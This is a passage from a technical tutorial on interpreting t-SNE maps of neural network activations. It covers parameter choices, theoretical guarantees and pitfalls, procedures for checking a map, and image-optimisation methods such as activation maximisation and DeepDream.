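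If PCA removes too much, classes that differ only in small details, such as two breeds of terrier, will merge on the map. One can check for this by comparing the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photographs before and after PCA. If many neighbours have changed, it is better to keep more components or skip PCA. t-SNE is still practical without PCA for 10,000 photographs.

### Perplexity

The default perplexity in all the programs discussed here is 30. Kobak and Berens tried 20, 50 and 80 on 23,822 mouse brain cells and got similar maps. A perplexity of 238, or 1% of the number of cells, gave a different map, in which large groups of related cell types moved together but some fine detail disappeared. They recommend combining the two scales when 1% of the data set is much larger than 30. The program computes the affinities once with each perplexity and averages them.

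For 10,000 photographs, 1% gives a perplexity of 100. Each photograph has only 49 others from its own class, so around half of its effective neighbours must belong to other classes. That may help to show which classes resemble each other, but it is a poor setting for judging how well the layer separates them. The example uses a perplexity of 30 for the main map and 100 for a second one. Too low a perplexity tends to break groups into fragments, while too high a value merges small groups with their surroundings.

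Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LambdaLens* that perplexity changes the probabilities t-SNE assigns to neighbours before the optimisation begins. Two maps with different perplexities are therefore solutions to different problems, and the one with the lower final cost is not necessarily better.

De Bodt and colleagues liken such settings to the focus of a microscope and recommend trying several values. For most uses, they recommend leaving purely technical settings, such as those that control the optimisation, at their defaults, which is sound advice as long as one knows what the defaults are.

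### Starting positions

Because t-SNE mainly preserves neighbours, the overall arrangement of a map depends heavily on where the points start. In 2021, Kobak and Linderman showed this with 7,000 points along a slightly noisy circle. t-SNE turned the circle into a knot when the points started at random positions, but recovered it when they started at their positions on the first two principal components.

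Kobak and Linderman were responding to Becht and colleagues, who had argued that UMAP preserves the overall structure of cell data better than t-SNE and gives more consistent results. That comparison had used a random start for t-SNE but an informative one for UMAP. Kobak and Linderman repeated it on the same three data sets, using both kinds of start with each method. For t-SNE, switching from a random start to a PCA start raised the correlation between distances in the data and on the map from 0.18–0.36 to 0.28–0.66. They also mapped random subsamples, and the correlation between positions on those maps and on the full map rose from 0.06–0.33 to 0.92–0.98. UMAP with a random start did about as badly as t-SNE with a random start.

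To initialise t-SNE with PCA, one takes the first two principal components, divides both by the standard deviation of the first, and multiplies the results by 0.0001. The scaling matters because t-SNE may fail to converge properly if the points start too far apart.

A PCA start imposes an arrangement on the map, but Kobak and Berens argue convincingly that a random start does too, and arbitrarily. However, a PCA start uses only two components, which limits how much information it carries. A rare, isolated group contributes little to the variance and may start in the middle of the map. In one of Kobak and Berens's own maps, two very distinct kinds of retinal cell ended up there. Each class in the example makes up only 0.5% of the photographs, so the placement of any one class deserves little trust.

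Maps need the same starting positions to be comparable. Wang and colleagues found that layouts from a graph-based variant of t-SNE varied between random starts by roughly 17–27% of the layout's size, after rotation and reflection for the best match. To compare AlexNet's fifth and seventh layers, one could start the second map from a shrunken copy of the first. Kobak and Berens aligned maps of an older and a newer set of cells in a similar way.

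The program can add a new point to a finished map by finding the point's ten nearest neighbours among the original data and placing it at the median of their map positions. This would be a convenient way to add photographs that the network misclassifies. But a photograph unlike any of the original 10,000 would still get a position, which may be misleading.

### Learning rate, exaggeration and number of steps

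The learning rate sets how far the points move at each step. For years, most programs used 200, which is too low for large data sets and can leave clusters in pieces. Belkina and colleagues (2019) proposed setting the rate to the number of points divided by 12, the usual multiplier during early exaggeration. Kobak and Berens adopted this rule whenever it gives more than 200. In their tests, raising the rate to about a tenth of the number of points preserved nearest neighbours better, but raising it further did not help.

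For 10,000 photographs, the rule gives a learning rate of 833. The equivalent setting in scikit-learn is 208, because scikit-learn includes the factor of 4 in the gradient and most other programs leave it out. According to its documentation, a rate that is too high can produce a ball in which every point is about equally far from its nearest neighbours, while a rate that is too low can press most points into a dense cloud with a few outliers.

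openTSNE's *Parameter guide* recommends an automatic rate equal to the number of points divided by the current exaggeration. This means 833 during early exaggeration and 10,000 afterwards, when the multiplier is 1. The documentation pages for two programs that can run on graphics processors, NVIDIA's *TSNE* and TorchDR's *TSNE*, list other defaults again. The step counts for openTSNE come from openTSNE's *API Reference*.

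| Program | Default start | Default learning rate for 10,000 points | Default number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | PCA | 208, equivalent to 833 elsewhere | up to 1,000 |
| openTSNE | PCA | 833, then 10,000 | 250 + 500 |
| NVIDIA | random | 200, with an adaptive method | up to 1,000 |
| TorchDR | PCA | automatic | up to 2,000 |

All four use 250 steps of early exaggeration. "Default settings" is still an inadequate description of how someone made a map, because defaults depend on the program and its version. For example, scikit-learn switched from a random start to PCA in version 1.2.

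In data sets with well over 100,000 points, clusters tend to expand after the early phase until little white space remains between them. For such data, Kobak and Berens keep a multiplier of 4 until the end. This makes the clusters more compact but changes the objective, so the white space is partly a result of the multiplier. The example doesn't need this setting.

One can plot the cost to judge whether the program has taken enough steps. If the cost is still falling noticeably at the end, the map needs more steps. If it rises during the early phase, the exaggeration or the learning rate may be too high.

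### Colouring and drawing the points

With 200 classes, readers can't tell the colours apart if each class has its own. One can instead colour the points by broader groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, or colour ten classes and leave the rest grey.

De Bodt and colleagues also recommend colouring the points by individual features and by information that t-SNE did not receive. For photographs, this could be the average brightness, the original file size or the website each came from. If a group of "wolves" consists of pictures with bright backgrounds, the layer may be responding to snow. Colouring by the activation of one unit shows where on the map that unit responds. Drawing thumbnails of the photographs at some of the points also helps.

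Several of the review's recommendations on drawing the map are easy to follow but often ignored. Plotting the points in random order and making them smaller and more transparent helps keep small groups from disappearing under large ones. The axes need no numbers or labels, because rotating or mirroring a t-SNE map doesn't change its meaning. Stretching the map in one direction does distort it, so both axes need the same scale.

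Strange shapes often point to a mistake in the data. De Bodt and colleagues give the example of an unusually elongated shape that appears because the table includes sample numbers as a column. They also advise against running a clustering or classification program on the two map coordinates, since its results would reflect the map's distortions. Such programs should use the 50 components or the original activations.

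### What to record

Another person can repeat the example with the following information.

| Stage | Array or setting in the example | Also record |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 200 classes × 50 validation photographs | list of files, cropping, colour adjustment |
| Activations | seventh layer, after the ReLU, dropout off: 10,000 × 4,096 | file with the network's weights |
| Scaling | each row scaled to length 1, Euclidean distance | any standardisation |
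| PCA | 10,000 × 50 | share of variance retained |
| Affinities | perplexity 30, about 90 neighbours per photograph | other perplexities tried |
| Start | first two components, scaled to 0.0001: 10,000 × 2 | random seed |
| Optimisation | learning rate 833 (208 in scikit-learn), exaggeration 12 for 250 steps, none for 750 | program and version, final cost, steps completed |
| Map | 10,000 × 2 | the coordinates themselves |

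The coordinates fill only 80 kilobytes, so researchers have little reason to publish only the picture. De Bodt and colleagues also ask researchers to state which methods and settings they tried. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether a tidy map is typical or was chosen as the best of many.

### Published maps of learned representations

Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) made an early map of a CNN in *DeCAF*, using a network closely modelled on AlexNet. They mapped ImageNet validation photographs using the first pooling layer and then the sixth layer, and coloured the points by broad category. The categories formed clear groups only in the sixth layer. They took this as support for the view that early layers detect simple patterns and later ones more meaningful content, but some of the contrast may arise because first-layer activations depend strongly on where each pattern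 lies in the picture. Their map of scene photographs is more striking, because indoor and outdoor scenes separated well even though the network had learned only to name objects.

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) mapped the last hidden layer of DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen image and the score. They let it play Space Invaders for two hours and coloured each game state's point on the map by the future reward that the network predicted. Points with similar predictions lay together. This was to be expected, because the network calculates its predictions from this layer in a single linear step, so states with nearly identical activations must have nearly identical predictions.

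Some screens that looked quite different also lay close together. Near the end of a level, for instance, the player's protective bunkers matter little, so screens with and without them could lie close together. The authors concluded that the network had learned representations that support successful play. In another map, states from a human player's game were arranged similarly to states from DQN's own games, which suggested that the representation also works for situations that DQN did not bring about itself.

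The Wikipedia map by de Bodt and colleagues is a recent example from a language model. The model, from the company Cohere, had converted each paragraph into 768 numbers. They ran openTSNE on these numbers with its default settings, without a preliminary PCA, and concluded that the clusters were meaningful and matched well-defined topics, such as video games or mathematics. Two details affect how much we can infer about the model from this match. The model processed each paragraph with its article's title in front, so paragraphs from the same article already shared some words. A second language model chose the topic names, which it gave to clusters that another program had found on the UMAP version of the map. De Bodt and colleagues warn that these clusters serve only to annotate the picture.

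On average, 26% of a paragraph's ten nearest neighbours in the model's representation were also among its ten nearest on the t-SNE map, compared with 8% for UMAP and less than 1% for a plot of the first two principal components. t-SNE was the best of the six methods tested by this measure, but its map still missed about three in four of these neighbours.

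## Checking what a t-SNE map shows

t-SNE provably separates clusters on the map if they are compact and far enough apart in the data. But a map with clean, widely spaced clusters can also come from data in which all the points are almost equally far apart, so anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about a network from such a map has to check it against the activations.

### What the proofs guarantee

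The proofs concern early exaggeration, the opening phase in which t-SNE multiplies all the affinities between data points. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that each cluster contracts exponentially fast during this phase until it fits inside a small ball. The ball is smaller when the cluster's points have less affinity with other clusters. Their result covers the default settings of the time, a multiplier of 12 and a learning rate of 200, for up to roughly 20,000 points.

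Two clusters could still contract to the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely with a random start, but their theorem doesn't rule it out. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) closed this gap in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* by also tracking the cluster centres. They assume that distances within a cluster are nearly equal, that distances between clusters are somewhat larger, and that no cluster has less than a tenth of the average number of points. With high probability, every point on the map is then at least twice as far from any point in another cluster as from any point in its own.

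t-SNE can separate clusters whose centres are much closer together than the radius of each cluster. In a Gaussian cloud with d dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, most points lie about √d from the centre. Arora and colleagues proved that t-SNE separates such clouds when their centres are only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 4,096 dimensions, the number of activations in AlexNet's seventh layer, the clouds would have a radius of about 64 and their centres could be on the order of 8 apart. A random projection onto two dimensions would need a separation on the order of 64.

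A group that stands apart on a t-SNE map may differ from the other points only in how tightly it is packed in the original data. Arora and colleagues also considered two Gaussian clouds with the same centre, one between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other, and proved that t-SNE gathers nearly all of the narrower cloud into a visible cluster.

Real activations may not meet the conditions of the 2018 proof. If a class contains ships photographed from close up to far away, the distances between its activations will vary a great deal. Bergam and colleagues point to work by Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), who collected real data sets that did not meet the conditions and whose known clusters t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. So if two classes overlap on a map, the layer may still separate them.

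### The same map from much weaker clusters

Conversely, Linderman and Steinerberger wrote that if t-SNE produces k clusters with a large multiplier and a small learning rate, the data contain exactly k clusters. But they define a cluster by its affinities, and data sets with very different distances can have the same affinities.

Bergam and colleagues proved this from a simple property of the formula. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance in the data multiplies the height of the Gaussian at each point by exp(−C/2σ²), and dividing by the total cancels this factor. Every width gives the same affinities as before, so the program chooses the same widths and draws the same map if it starts from the same positions.

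Points A, B and C at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have squared distances of 1 (AB), 4 (BC) and 9 (AC). Adding 100 to each gives 101, 104 and 109. C was three times as far from A as B was, but is now only √(109/101) ≈ 1.04 times as far. The new points form a nearly equilateral triangle instead of a line, but t-SNE treats the two data sets identically.

The silhouette score measures how much weaker the clusters have become. A point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means a clear separation, and a score near 0 means almost none. If A and B form one cluster and C is on its own, A's score is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67 before the change and 0.04 after it. Bergam and colleagues proved that one can shrink the average score of any clustered data set by any factor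 without changing the set of maps on which t-SNE can settle. This holds even if the clusters on the map have a perfect score of 1.

They also tried it on real data, 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers. To build an "impostor" data set, they shrank all the squared distances, added 1 to each, and computed new coordinates that fitted the results. The clusters in the impostor were much weaker, but its map was essentially indistinguishable from the original's. Each cell had the same neighbours in the same order in both data sets. So the map was right about which cells were closest to each other but didn't show how much closer they were. A map of a layer could likewise look the same whether the network separates dogs from cats by a wide margin or a narrow one.

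Small changes in the distances between points can also change a t-SNE map greatly. Bergam and colleagues started from 200 points that were all exactly the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE produced very different maps. This is an extreme case, but distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal.

The exact form of the trick needs many dimensions, because adding a constant to all the squared distances between n points produces a data set that fills n − 1 dimensions. The 10,000 photographs in the earlier example would need 9,999, but AlexNet's seventh layer has only 4,096. Reducing the data with PCA first also breaks the exact equivalence. However, in an experiment with 1,000 points from two Gaussians in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues applied PCA first and still found similar maps for data sets with very different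 silhouette scores.

Noise can have nearly the same effect as adding a constant to every squared distance. If each of the 4,096 activations contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the squared distance between two similar photographs increases by about 2 × 4,096 × 0.01 = 82, give or take 2. The noise makes all distances look alike, but t-SNE disregards most of it.

Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. When they raised the number of dimensions of two Gaussian clusters from 250 to 4,000, the distances between points became increasingly equal, but the map looked the same. A low silhouette score in the original activations is therefore not enough to dismiss a cluster, which may be a real group obscured by a lot of noise.

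### Added points and outliers

A single extra point can hide clusters that t-SNE would otherwise show. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed the two clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while a PCA plot hardly changed.

In so many dimensions, the 400 points are all about equally far apart, and each is about 1.4 times as far from the others as from the mean. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the data and took up much of the affinity that had held the clusters together. The effect is stronger at low perplexities and persisted with 5,000 points. One added point did less damage with UMAP.

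In a layer's activations, one image could by accident be a near neighbour of many others, for instance if it is blank or badly corrupted and its representation is close to the average. Counting how often each image appears among the ten nearest neighbours of the others shows whether this has happened. The average count is ten, so if one image appears thousands of times, it is worth making the map again without it.

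In the same paper, Bergam and colleagues tested t-SNE on a language model's representations of 2,225 BBC news articles about five topics, with 1,024 numbers per article. They added 220 artificial points, each a blend of a cluster centre and ten randomly chosen articles. This halved the map's silhouette score, calculated for the original articles and their topics. Adding 1,100 points far outside the data did not degrade the clusters, and t-SNE placed these distant points among the rest.

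This is a strength for clusters, but it makes t-SNE a poor tool for finding outliers. Bergam and colleagues measure how far out a point lies by the widest empty strip between it and the other points. They divide the strip's width by the largest distance between any two of the other points, or by 1 if that distance is less than 1. The result can be arbitrarily large in the original data. On a t-SNE map that has settled, it cannot exceed about 3.27 when there are many points, and it was seldom above 0.2 in their experiments. t-SNE guarantees even the most remote point some affinity to the others, which pulls it towards the rest of the map.

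A t-SNE map can hide outliers. In a test on 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, a flat boundary in the 30-dimensional data could separate any one fraudulent transaction from all the regular ones. PCA kept most of the fraudulent transactions apart from the regular ones, but t-SNE mixed them in. Sorting photographs by the distance to their nearest neighbours in the activations is a better way to find those unlike anything else in a collection.

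### Cluster sizes and gaps

Wattenberg and colleagues warned in 2016 against reading meaning into the sizes of clusters on a t-SNE map or the distances between them. Both warnings follow from how t-SNE calculates affinities.

t-SNE adapts its Gaussian widths to the density of the data. When two clusters are far apart and each has many more points than the perplexity, making all the distances within one of them ten times as large doesn't change the map. A class with widely varying photographs may therefore take up no more space on the map than one with nearly identical photographs.

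The gap between two clusters on a t-SNE map is not a reliable measure of how far apart they are in the original data. If two points in different clusters are ten Gaussian widths apart, the height of the curve at that distance is exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². At twenty widths it is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Both are effectively zero, so doubling the distance between the clusters doesn't move them further apart on the map. Even with a PCA start, a map can't show, for example, that the network represents wolves as more similar to huskies than to foxes.

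In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) say it is a common mistake to believe that the distance between two clusters reflects their similarity. They found frequent misinterpretations, especially of the plots, in 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that used t-SNE, PCA or related methods.

Empty space between clusters can also mislead. De Bodt and colleagues mapped the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations. They note that a t-SNE or UMAP map may place someone whose parents come from different continents inside one cluster instead of between two. PCA showed a more continuous picture. Similarly, if a layer represents a photograph as halfway between two classes, the map may still place it inside one cluster.

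### Neighbourhoods that don't fit on a flat map

Some of the errors would remain even if the optimisation were perfect. Suppose an image has six neighbours, and no two of them are neighbours of each other. A faithful map would place all six closer than some distance r to the central image and at least r from each other. The directions from the central image to any two of them would then differ by more than 60 degrees. The six angles between adjacent directions would add up to more than 360 degrees, which is impossible, so the map has to misplace at least one image.

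*Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that conflicts of this kind are very common. It describes a data set as a graph that links every two neighbouring points. For all but a tiny fraction of graphs, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points farther away grows with the logarithm of the number of points. This remains true even if some non-neighbours are allowed to be closer than some neighbours. Graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours need almost as many dimensions. Clear clusters don't solve the problem if the map has to keep all neighbours strictly closer than all other points. No fixed number of dimensions, whether two or fifty, is enough for most large data sets of this kind.

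The result has limited bearing on an actual map because it concerns typical graphs out of all possible ones, and the neighbour graph of photographs in a trained layer is not random. The bound is also weak at ordinary sizes. For 10,000 points with ten neighbours each, the formula gives about 1.5 dimensions, fewer than the two a flat map has. Measuring how many neighbours a particular map has lost requires counting them directly.

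### The dispute over trusting such maps

Researchers in cell biology, where these maps are common, disagree about whether to use them at all. Chari and Pachter argued in 2023 that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable even for exploring data, and disparagingly compared the maps to art. Bergam and colleagues credit Chari and Pachter with systematic evidence that maps of single-cell data are heavily distorted and often misrepresent neighbourhoods and clusters. According to de Bodt and colleagues, some critics have called for scientists to stop using the maps entirely.

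Lause, Berens and Kobak replied in 2024, defending the maps' practical value. De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak, take a similar position. They tested six methods on four data sets and found that t-SNE kept more of each point's nearest neighbours than the other methods did. PCA and multidimensional scaling, which is designed to maintain all distances, preserved the overall structure better. De Bodt and colleagues write that Lause and colleagues' comparison and several other comparisons had found the same pattern.

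Both sides accept that t-SNE maps distort the data but disagree about what the maps are for. De Bodt and colleagues value them for revealing things nobody was looking for, such as duplicated samples, wrong labels or, in one collection of abstracts, clusters of retracted papers. They also say that researchers should not base definitive statements on a map and should test every hypothesis independently.

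The defence is convincing on these terms. If a map leads someone to forty duplicate photographs, it has been useful even if it lost many neighbours, because anyone can open the files and confirm that they are duplicates. But the criticism still applies to the many papers that offer the map itself as the evidence.

### A procedure for checking a map

Suppose a map of AlexNet's seventh layer shows terriers in a cluster separate from all other dogs, and someone concludes that the network has learned what terriers have in common. The following checks use the 10,000 photographs from the earlier example and the breed labels supplied with them. The labels must be independent of the map, because a test of whether photographs belong together is biased if they were grouped by their positions on the map.

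A first check is the measure from the Wikipedia example, the share of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours that the map has kept. A random map would keep 10/9,999 of them on average, or about 0.1%. De Bodt and colleagues point out that the share is hard to judge on its own, because nobody knows the best value that a flat map of the data could reach. It is more useful for comparing maps, or parts of one map. Colouring each point by its own share shows where the map is least reliable. If the terriers have kept far fewer neighbours than the other dogs, their arrangement within the island means little.

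The next step is to test the claim on the original activations, without the map. One calculates the silhouette score of terriers against other dogs, then shuffles the labels among the dogs and recalculates it, perhaps a hundred times. The real score should be clearly higher than all the shuffled ones. Because noise can push the score close to zero, one should also find what proportion of each terrier's ten nearest neighbours among the dogs are terriers, and compare it with the proportion among all the dogs. If the proportion is higher among the neighbours but the silhouette score is low, the layer does group terriers together, though perhaps without separating them widely from other dogs.

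Spectral clustering is a bad choice for confirming an island in a t-SNE map, because t-SNE's early exaggeration works in much the same way. Linderman and Steinerberger therefore warn against using the two methods to verify each other. If both find the same island, both may be wrong for the same reason.

If the terriers do not form the expected island, the affinities can help to explain why. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) describes two scores for how well the affinities match a set of labels before t-SNE draws the map. Precision is the share of a point's total affinity that belongs to points with the same label. Recall reflects how many points with the same label it has any affinity with, and is needed because precision alone would favour very small neighbourhoods. If both scores are high and the map still mixes the breeds, the layout is at fault,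 and running t-SNE from a different starting layout may help. If precision is low, no layout can be expected to show the island, and the cause is the layer, the perplexity or the labels.

Repeating t-SNE with several seeds and perplexities shows whether an island of points depends on a single run. The seed comparison needs random starts, because changing the seed has very little effect when the map starts from PCA. A small island that appears at a perplexity of 30 but not at 100 may still be real, but one that appears in only two of ten random starts deserves little trust.

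However, a map can be stable across runs and still show misleading patterns. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP on 31 data sets, up to 1,000 times each. On a data set of three-dimensional circles, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. On points from a single three-dimensional Gaussian, which contains no clusters, the maps were extremely stable. The median of 1,000 aligned maps looked almost the same as any one of them, including dense and empty patches that did not reflect real structure. A new seed changes only the program's random choices, so any accidental clumps in the sample are present in every run.

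Nylund and colleagues therefore change the data as well. Before each run they add a little noise or leave out some of the points, then align the maps and take each point's median position. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the spurious patterns without much effect on the usual quality measures. Stronger changes generally preserved the large-scale structure better and the local structure worse. Nylund and colleagues tested only UMAP with its default settings, so the right amount of noise for t-SNE may be different. Leaving out a random tenth of the photographs each time is a reasonable start.

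Another check is to run t-SNE on data that is certain to contain no real groups. Shuffling each of the 50 PCA columns separately produces such data, because every photograph receives a random mixture of other photographs' values. Each column keeps its spread, but the combinations of values that distinguished terriers, for example, are lost. If t-SNE still draws islands, similar islands on the real map need strong support from the other checks.

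A PCA plot is a useful comparison because it preserves outliers and shows gradual transitions. If the terriers also stand apart there, the island is not an artefact of t-SNE. If they don't, that is only weak evidence against the island, because the first two components may contain very little of the variance. In the Wikipedia data that de Bodt and colleagues mapped, those two components contained less than 7% of it. Plotting the third, fourth and fifth components is worthwhile before dismissing the island.

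All of these checks concern the activations. To test the original claim about what the network had learned, one runs the same photographs through an untrained copy of AlexNet, with random weights, and repeats every step with the same settings. Even random filters respond to colour, brightness and the position of the object, so some groups may appear in both maps. The share of terriers among a terrier's nearest neighbours is a better basis for comparison than the look of the two maps. If it is 70% in the trained network and 15% in the untrained one, training made most of the difference, but if the untrained network reaches 65%, the photographs probably have something simpler in common, such as the same green lawn.

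## Changing an image to strengthen what a network detects

A t-SNE map can't show which features of the photographs led to a grouping. Activation maximisation, whose best-known variant is DeepDream, explores this by changing an image to strengthen the network's response, so that a person can look at what appears.

### Climbing the gradient

The user picks a starting image and a target, such as a unit or a class score. The program then runs gradient ascent on the pixels for dozens or thousands of steps, and the user compares the result with the starting image.

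Suppose a linear unit has weights (1, −2, 0.5) and its input is (0.2, 0.1, 0.4). The activation is 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.2, and its gradient with respect to the input is the list of weights. Adding 0.1 times the gradient changes the input to (0.3, −0.1, 0.45), which raises the activation to 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.225 = 0.725.

Each further step would add another 0.525, without end. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced activation maximisation and stopped this growth by fixing the input's length (the square root of the sum of its squared values). After every step, they rescaled the image to the average length of the images in the data set. In the example, the starting input has a length of 0.458. The best input of that length is (0.2, −0.4, 0.1), which equals the weights multiplied by 0.2 and gives an activation of 1.05.

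Erhan and colleagues tried it on the second and third layers of two kinds of networks, trained on handwritten digits or on 12 × 12 pixel patches of photographs. For each unit, they started nine times from random pixels. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the patterns mostly activated only the unit they were made for. With 20 × 20 pixel patches, however, different starts no longer led to the same pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple.

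In *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi optimised four images for each of several CNN units, starting each image from different noise. For one unit, the four images looked like variants of a vehicle's wheel. An optimised image is therefore one example of what activates a unit, and others may look quite different.

### Choosing a target

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* applied the method to large image classifiers in 2013, using class scores as the target. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used it throughout GoogLeNet and described the main choices involved in using it.

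| Target | What the program raises | What the image can show |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | one activation | a pattern that activates the filter at one position |
| Channel | one filter's activations at all positions | similar patterns across the whole image |
| Layer | half the sum of the layer's squared activations | patterns that the layer detects in the starting image |
| Class | the class score before the softmax | things that count as evidence for the class |

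Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better images of a class by maximising its score before the softmax than by maximising its probability after it. The probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. If three classes each have a score of 2, for example, lowering two of the scores to −1 raises the probability of the third from 33% to 91%, without adding anything to the image that looks like the third class. Olah and his colleagues note, though, that the reason may instead be that the softmax makes the optimisation harder.

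Instead of optimising an image, one can look for the photographs that activate a unit most. Erhan and colleagues considered this, but it can be hard to tell what the photographs have in common and which part of each matters. If they all show dogs on lawns, the unit may be responding to the dogs or to the lawns. An optimised image helps to distinguish the two, because the optimisation favours adding a lawn only if the lawn raises the activation.

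Photographs show variety better than a single optimised image does. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised an image for one GoogLeNet unit and found eyes and downward curves, as on the top of a dog's head. They then optimised several images together, adding a term to the objective that favours differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better description of what the unit detects. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur. For another unit, the same technique produced images of cats, foxes and cars, which no single description fits. However, the added term can introduce unrelated details just to make the images differ.

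### DeepDream's objective

DeepDream usually targets a whole layer and raises ½ Σ aᵢ², where aᵢ is the activation of unit i. The slope of ½a² is a, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is

Σᵢ aᵢ ∇aᵢ

This is the sum of the units' gradients, each multiplied by the unit's current activation. A unit with an activation of 30 therefore has thirty times the weight of one with an activation of 1, and a unit with an activation of zero has none.

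Suppose two linear units have activations of 3 and 1, and each has a weight vector of length 1. If they depend on different pixels, a step of 0.1 raises the activations to 3.3 and 1.1. If they share pixels and their weights partly conflict, with a dot product of −0.5, the same step raises the stronger unit to 3.25 but lowers the weaker one to 0.95.

Mordvintsev and colleagues illustrate the resulting feedback loop with a cloud that looks a little like a bird. The first step makes the cloud more birdlike, which strengthens the network's response to birds, so the next step makes it more birdlike still. After enough steps, the cloud becomes a detailed bird.

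### The released code

Google published its code two weeks after the original blog post. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) announced the release in *DeepDream* and invited readers to choose their own photographs, layers and numbers of steps. The code is a short notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, and its default target is a middle layer of GoogLeNet.

At each step, the program shifts the image by a random amount of up to 32 pixels in each direction. It computes the gradient, divides it by its mean absolute value, multiplies it by 1.5 and adds it to the image. Each step therefore changes colour values by an average of 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 255, however large or small the gradient is. The program then undoes the shift and limits colour values to the valid range.

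The program takes ten of these steps at each of four image sizes, which the notebook calls octaves. For a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, the widths are 373, 522, 731 and 1,024. After processing the smallest version, the program subtracts the original photograph at that size, which leaves only the added detail. It enlarges this detail, adds it to the next version of the photograph and continues from there. A pattern 100 pixels wide covers more than a quarter of the smallest version's width but only about a tenth of the largest's, so large shapes can emerge first, with finer ones inside them.

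The notebook also shows how to feed the output back into the network a hundred times, zooming in by about 5% each time. After a while, the original photograph no longer affects the result, and some patterns keep returning. The program can also use a second picture, such as a photograph of flowers, as a guide. It then changes the image so that the activations at each position more closely match the most similar ones in the guide.

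Google's *deepdream* repository has been read-only since December 2023, but other versions exist. Keras' *Deep Dream* targets four layers at once, with greater weight on the deeper ones, and takes 20 steps at each of three image sizes. Different versions can therefore turn the same photograph into quite different pictures, even with their default settings.

### Caricatures

Mahendran and Vedaldi call their version of the idea caricaturisation. Their program also starts from a photograph and strengthens what a layer detects in it, but it fixes each unit's weight at the start. If x₀ is the photograph and Φ(x₀) its representation, the program changes the image x to increase the dot product of Φ(x) with max(0, Φ(x₀)). An image prior keeps the pixels within range and the picture fairly smooth.

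On a layer after a ReLU, the first step in making a caricature has the same direction as DeepDream's, apart from the effect of the prior. The methods then diverge. If a unit starts at zero and becomes active by accident, DeepDream begins to amplify it, but the caricature's objective still gives it no weight. A caricature is therefore more closely tied to the original photograph, so it is better for studying how a layer responds to that photograph.

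In caricatures of a red fox photograph made with the CNN VGG-M, the first layers mainly made the colours more saturated. The second convolutional layer strengthened long, straight structures, the fourth round ones, and the fifth the fox's head. The fully connected layers produced mixtures of fox heads, some in the background, where the photograph had none. So a caricature can add features in the wrong place even when the weights are fixed.

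### What the 2015 pictures support

In the original blog post, Mordvintsev and colleagues report that low layers tended to produce strokes and simple ornaments, while high layers produced complex shapes or even whole animals. If the photograph and network are the same, this comparison supports the view that deeper layers respond to more complex patterns, but it does not show that they have lost the information about strokes. A larger change in the picture also does not show that a layer responds more strongly, because the released code gives every layer the same average step size.

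The result also depends on the photograph. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared on leaves. To find out how much the training data contributed, one can keep the photograph and settings the same and switch to a network with the same design but trained on different data. If the animals disappear with a network trained on scenes, the first network's training data probably accounts for them. To check whether the network would have labelled the original cloud a bird, one can look at the original photograph's class scores, since a bird in the finished picture is not evidence of this.

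The most useful picture in the post was made by increasing a class score. Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images for "dumbbell", and the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and concluded that it had not fully learned what a dumbbell is.

The picture doesn't fully support that conclusion. The arms are good evidence that something about an arm raises the dumbbell score, because a simple smoothness constraint contains no information about arms. But the network might still give a high score to a dumbbell on a rack and a low score to an arm by itself. Testing it on photographs of each would settle this, and counting the training pictures would show whether dumbbells without arms were really missing.

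Occlusion, or covering parts of an image, is another way to follow up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded how the network's output changed. Moving a 32-pixel square in steps of 16 pixels across a 224 × 224 image takes 13 × 13 = 169 runs of the network and no gradients. If the dumbbell score drops when the square covers the arm, either the score for that photograph depended on the arm or the square itself disturbed the network. If the score stays the same, the arm may still matter, because the rest of the image may be enough without it.

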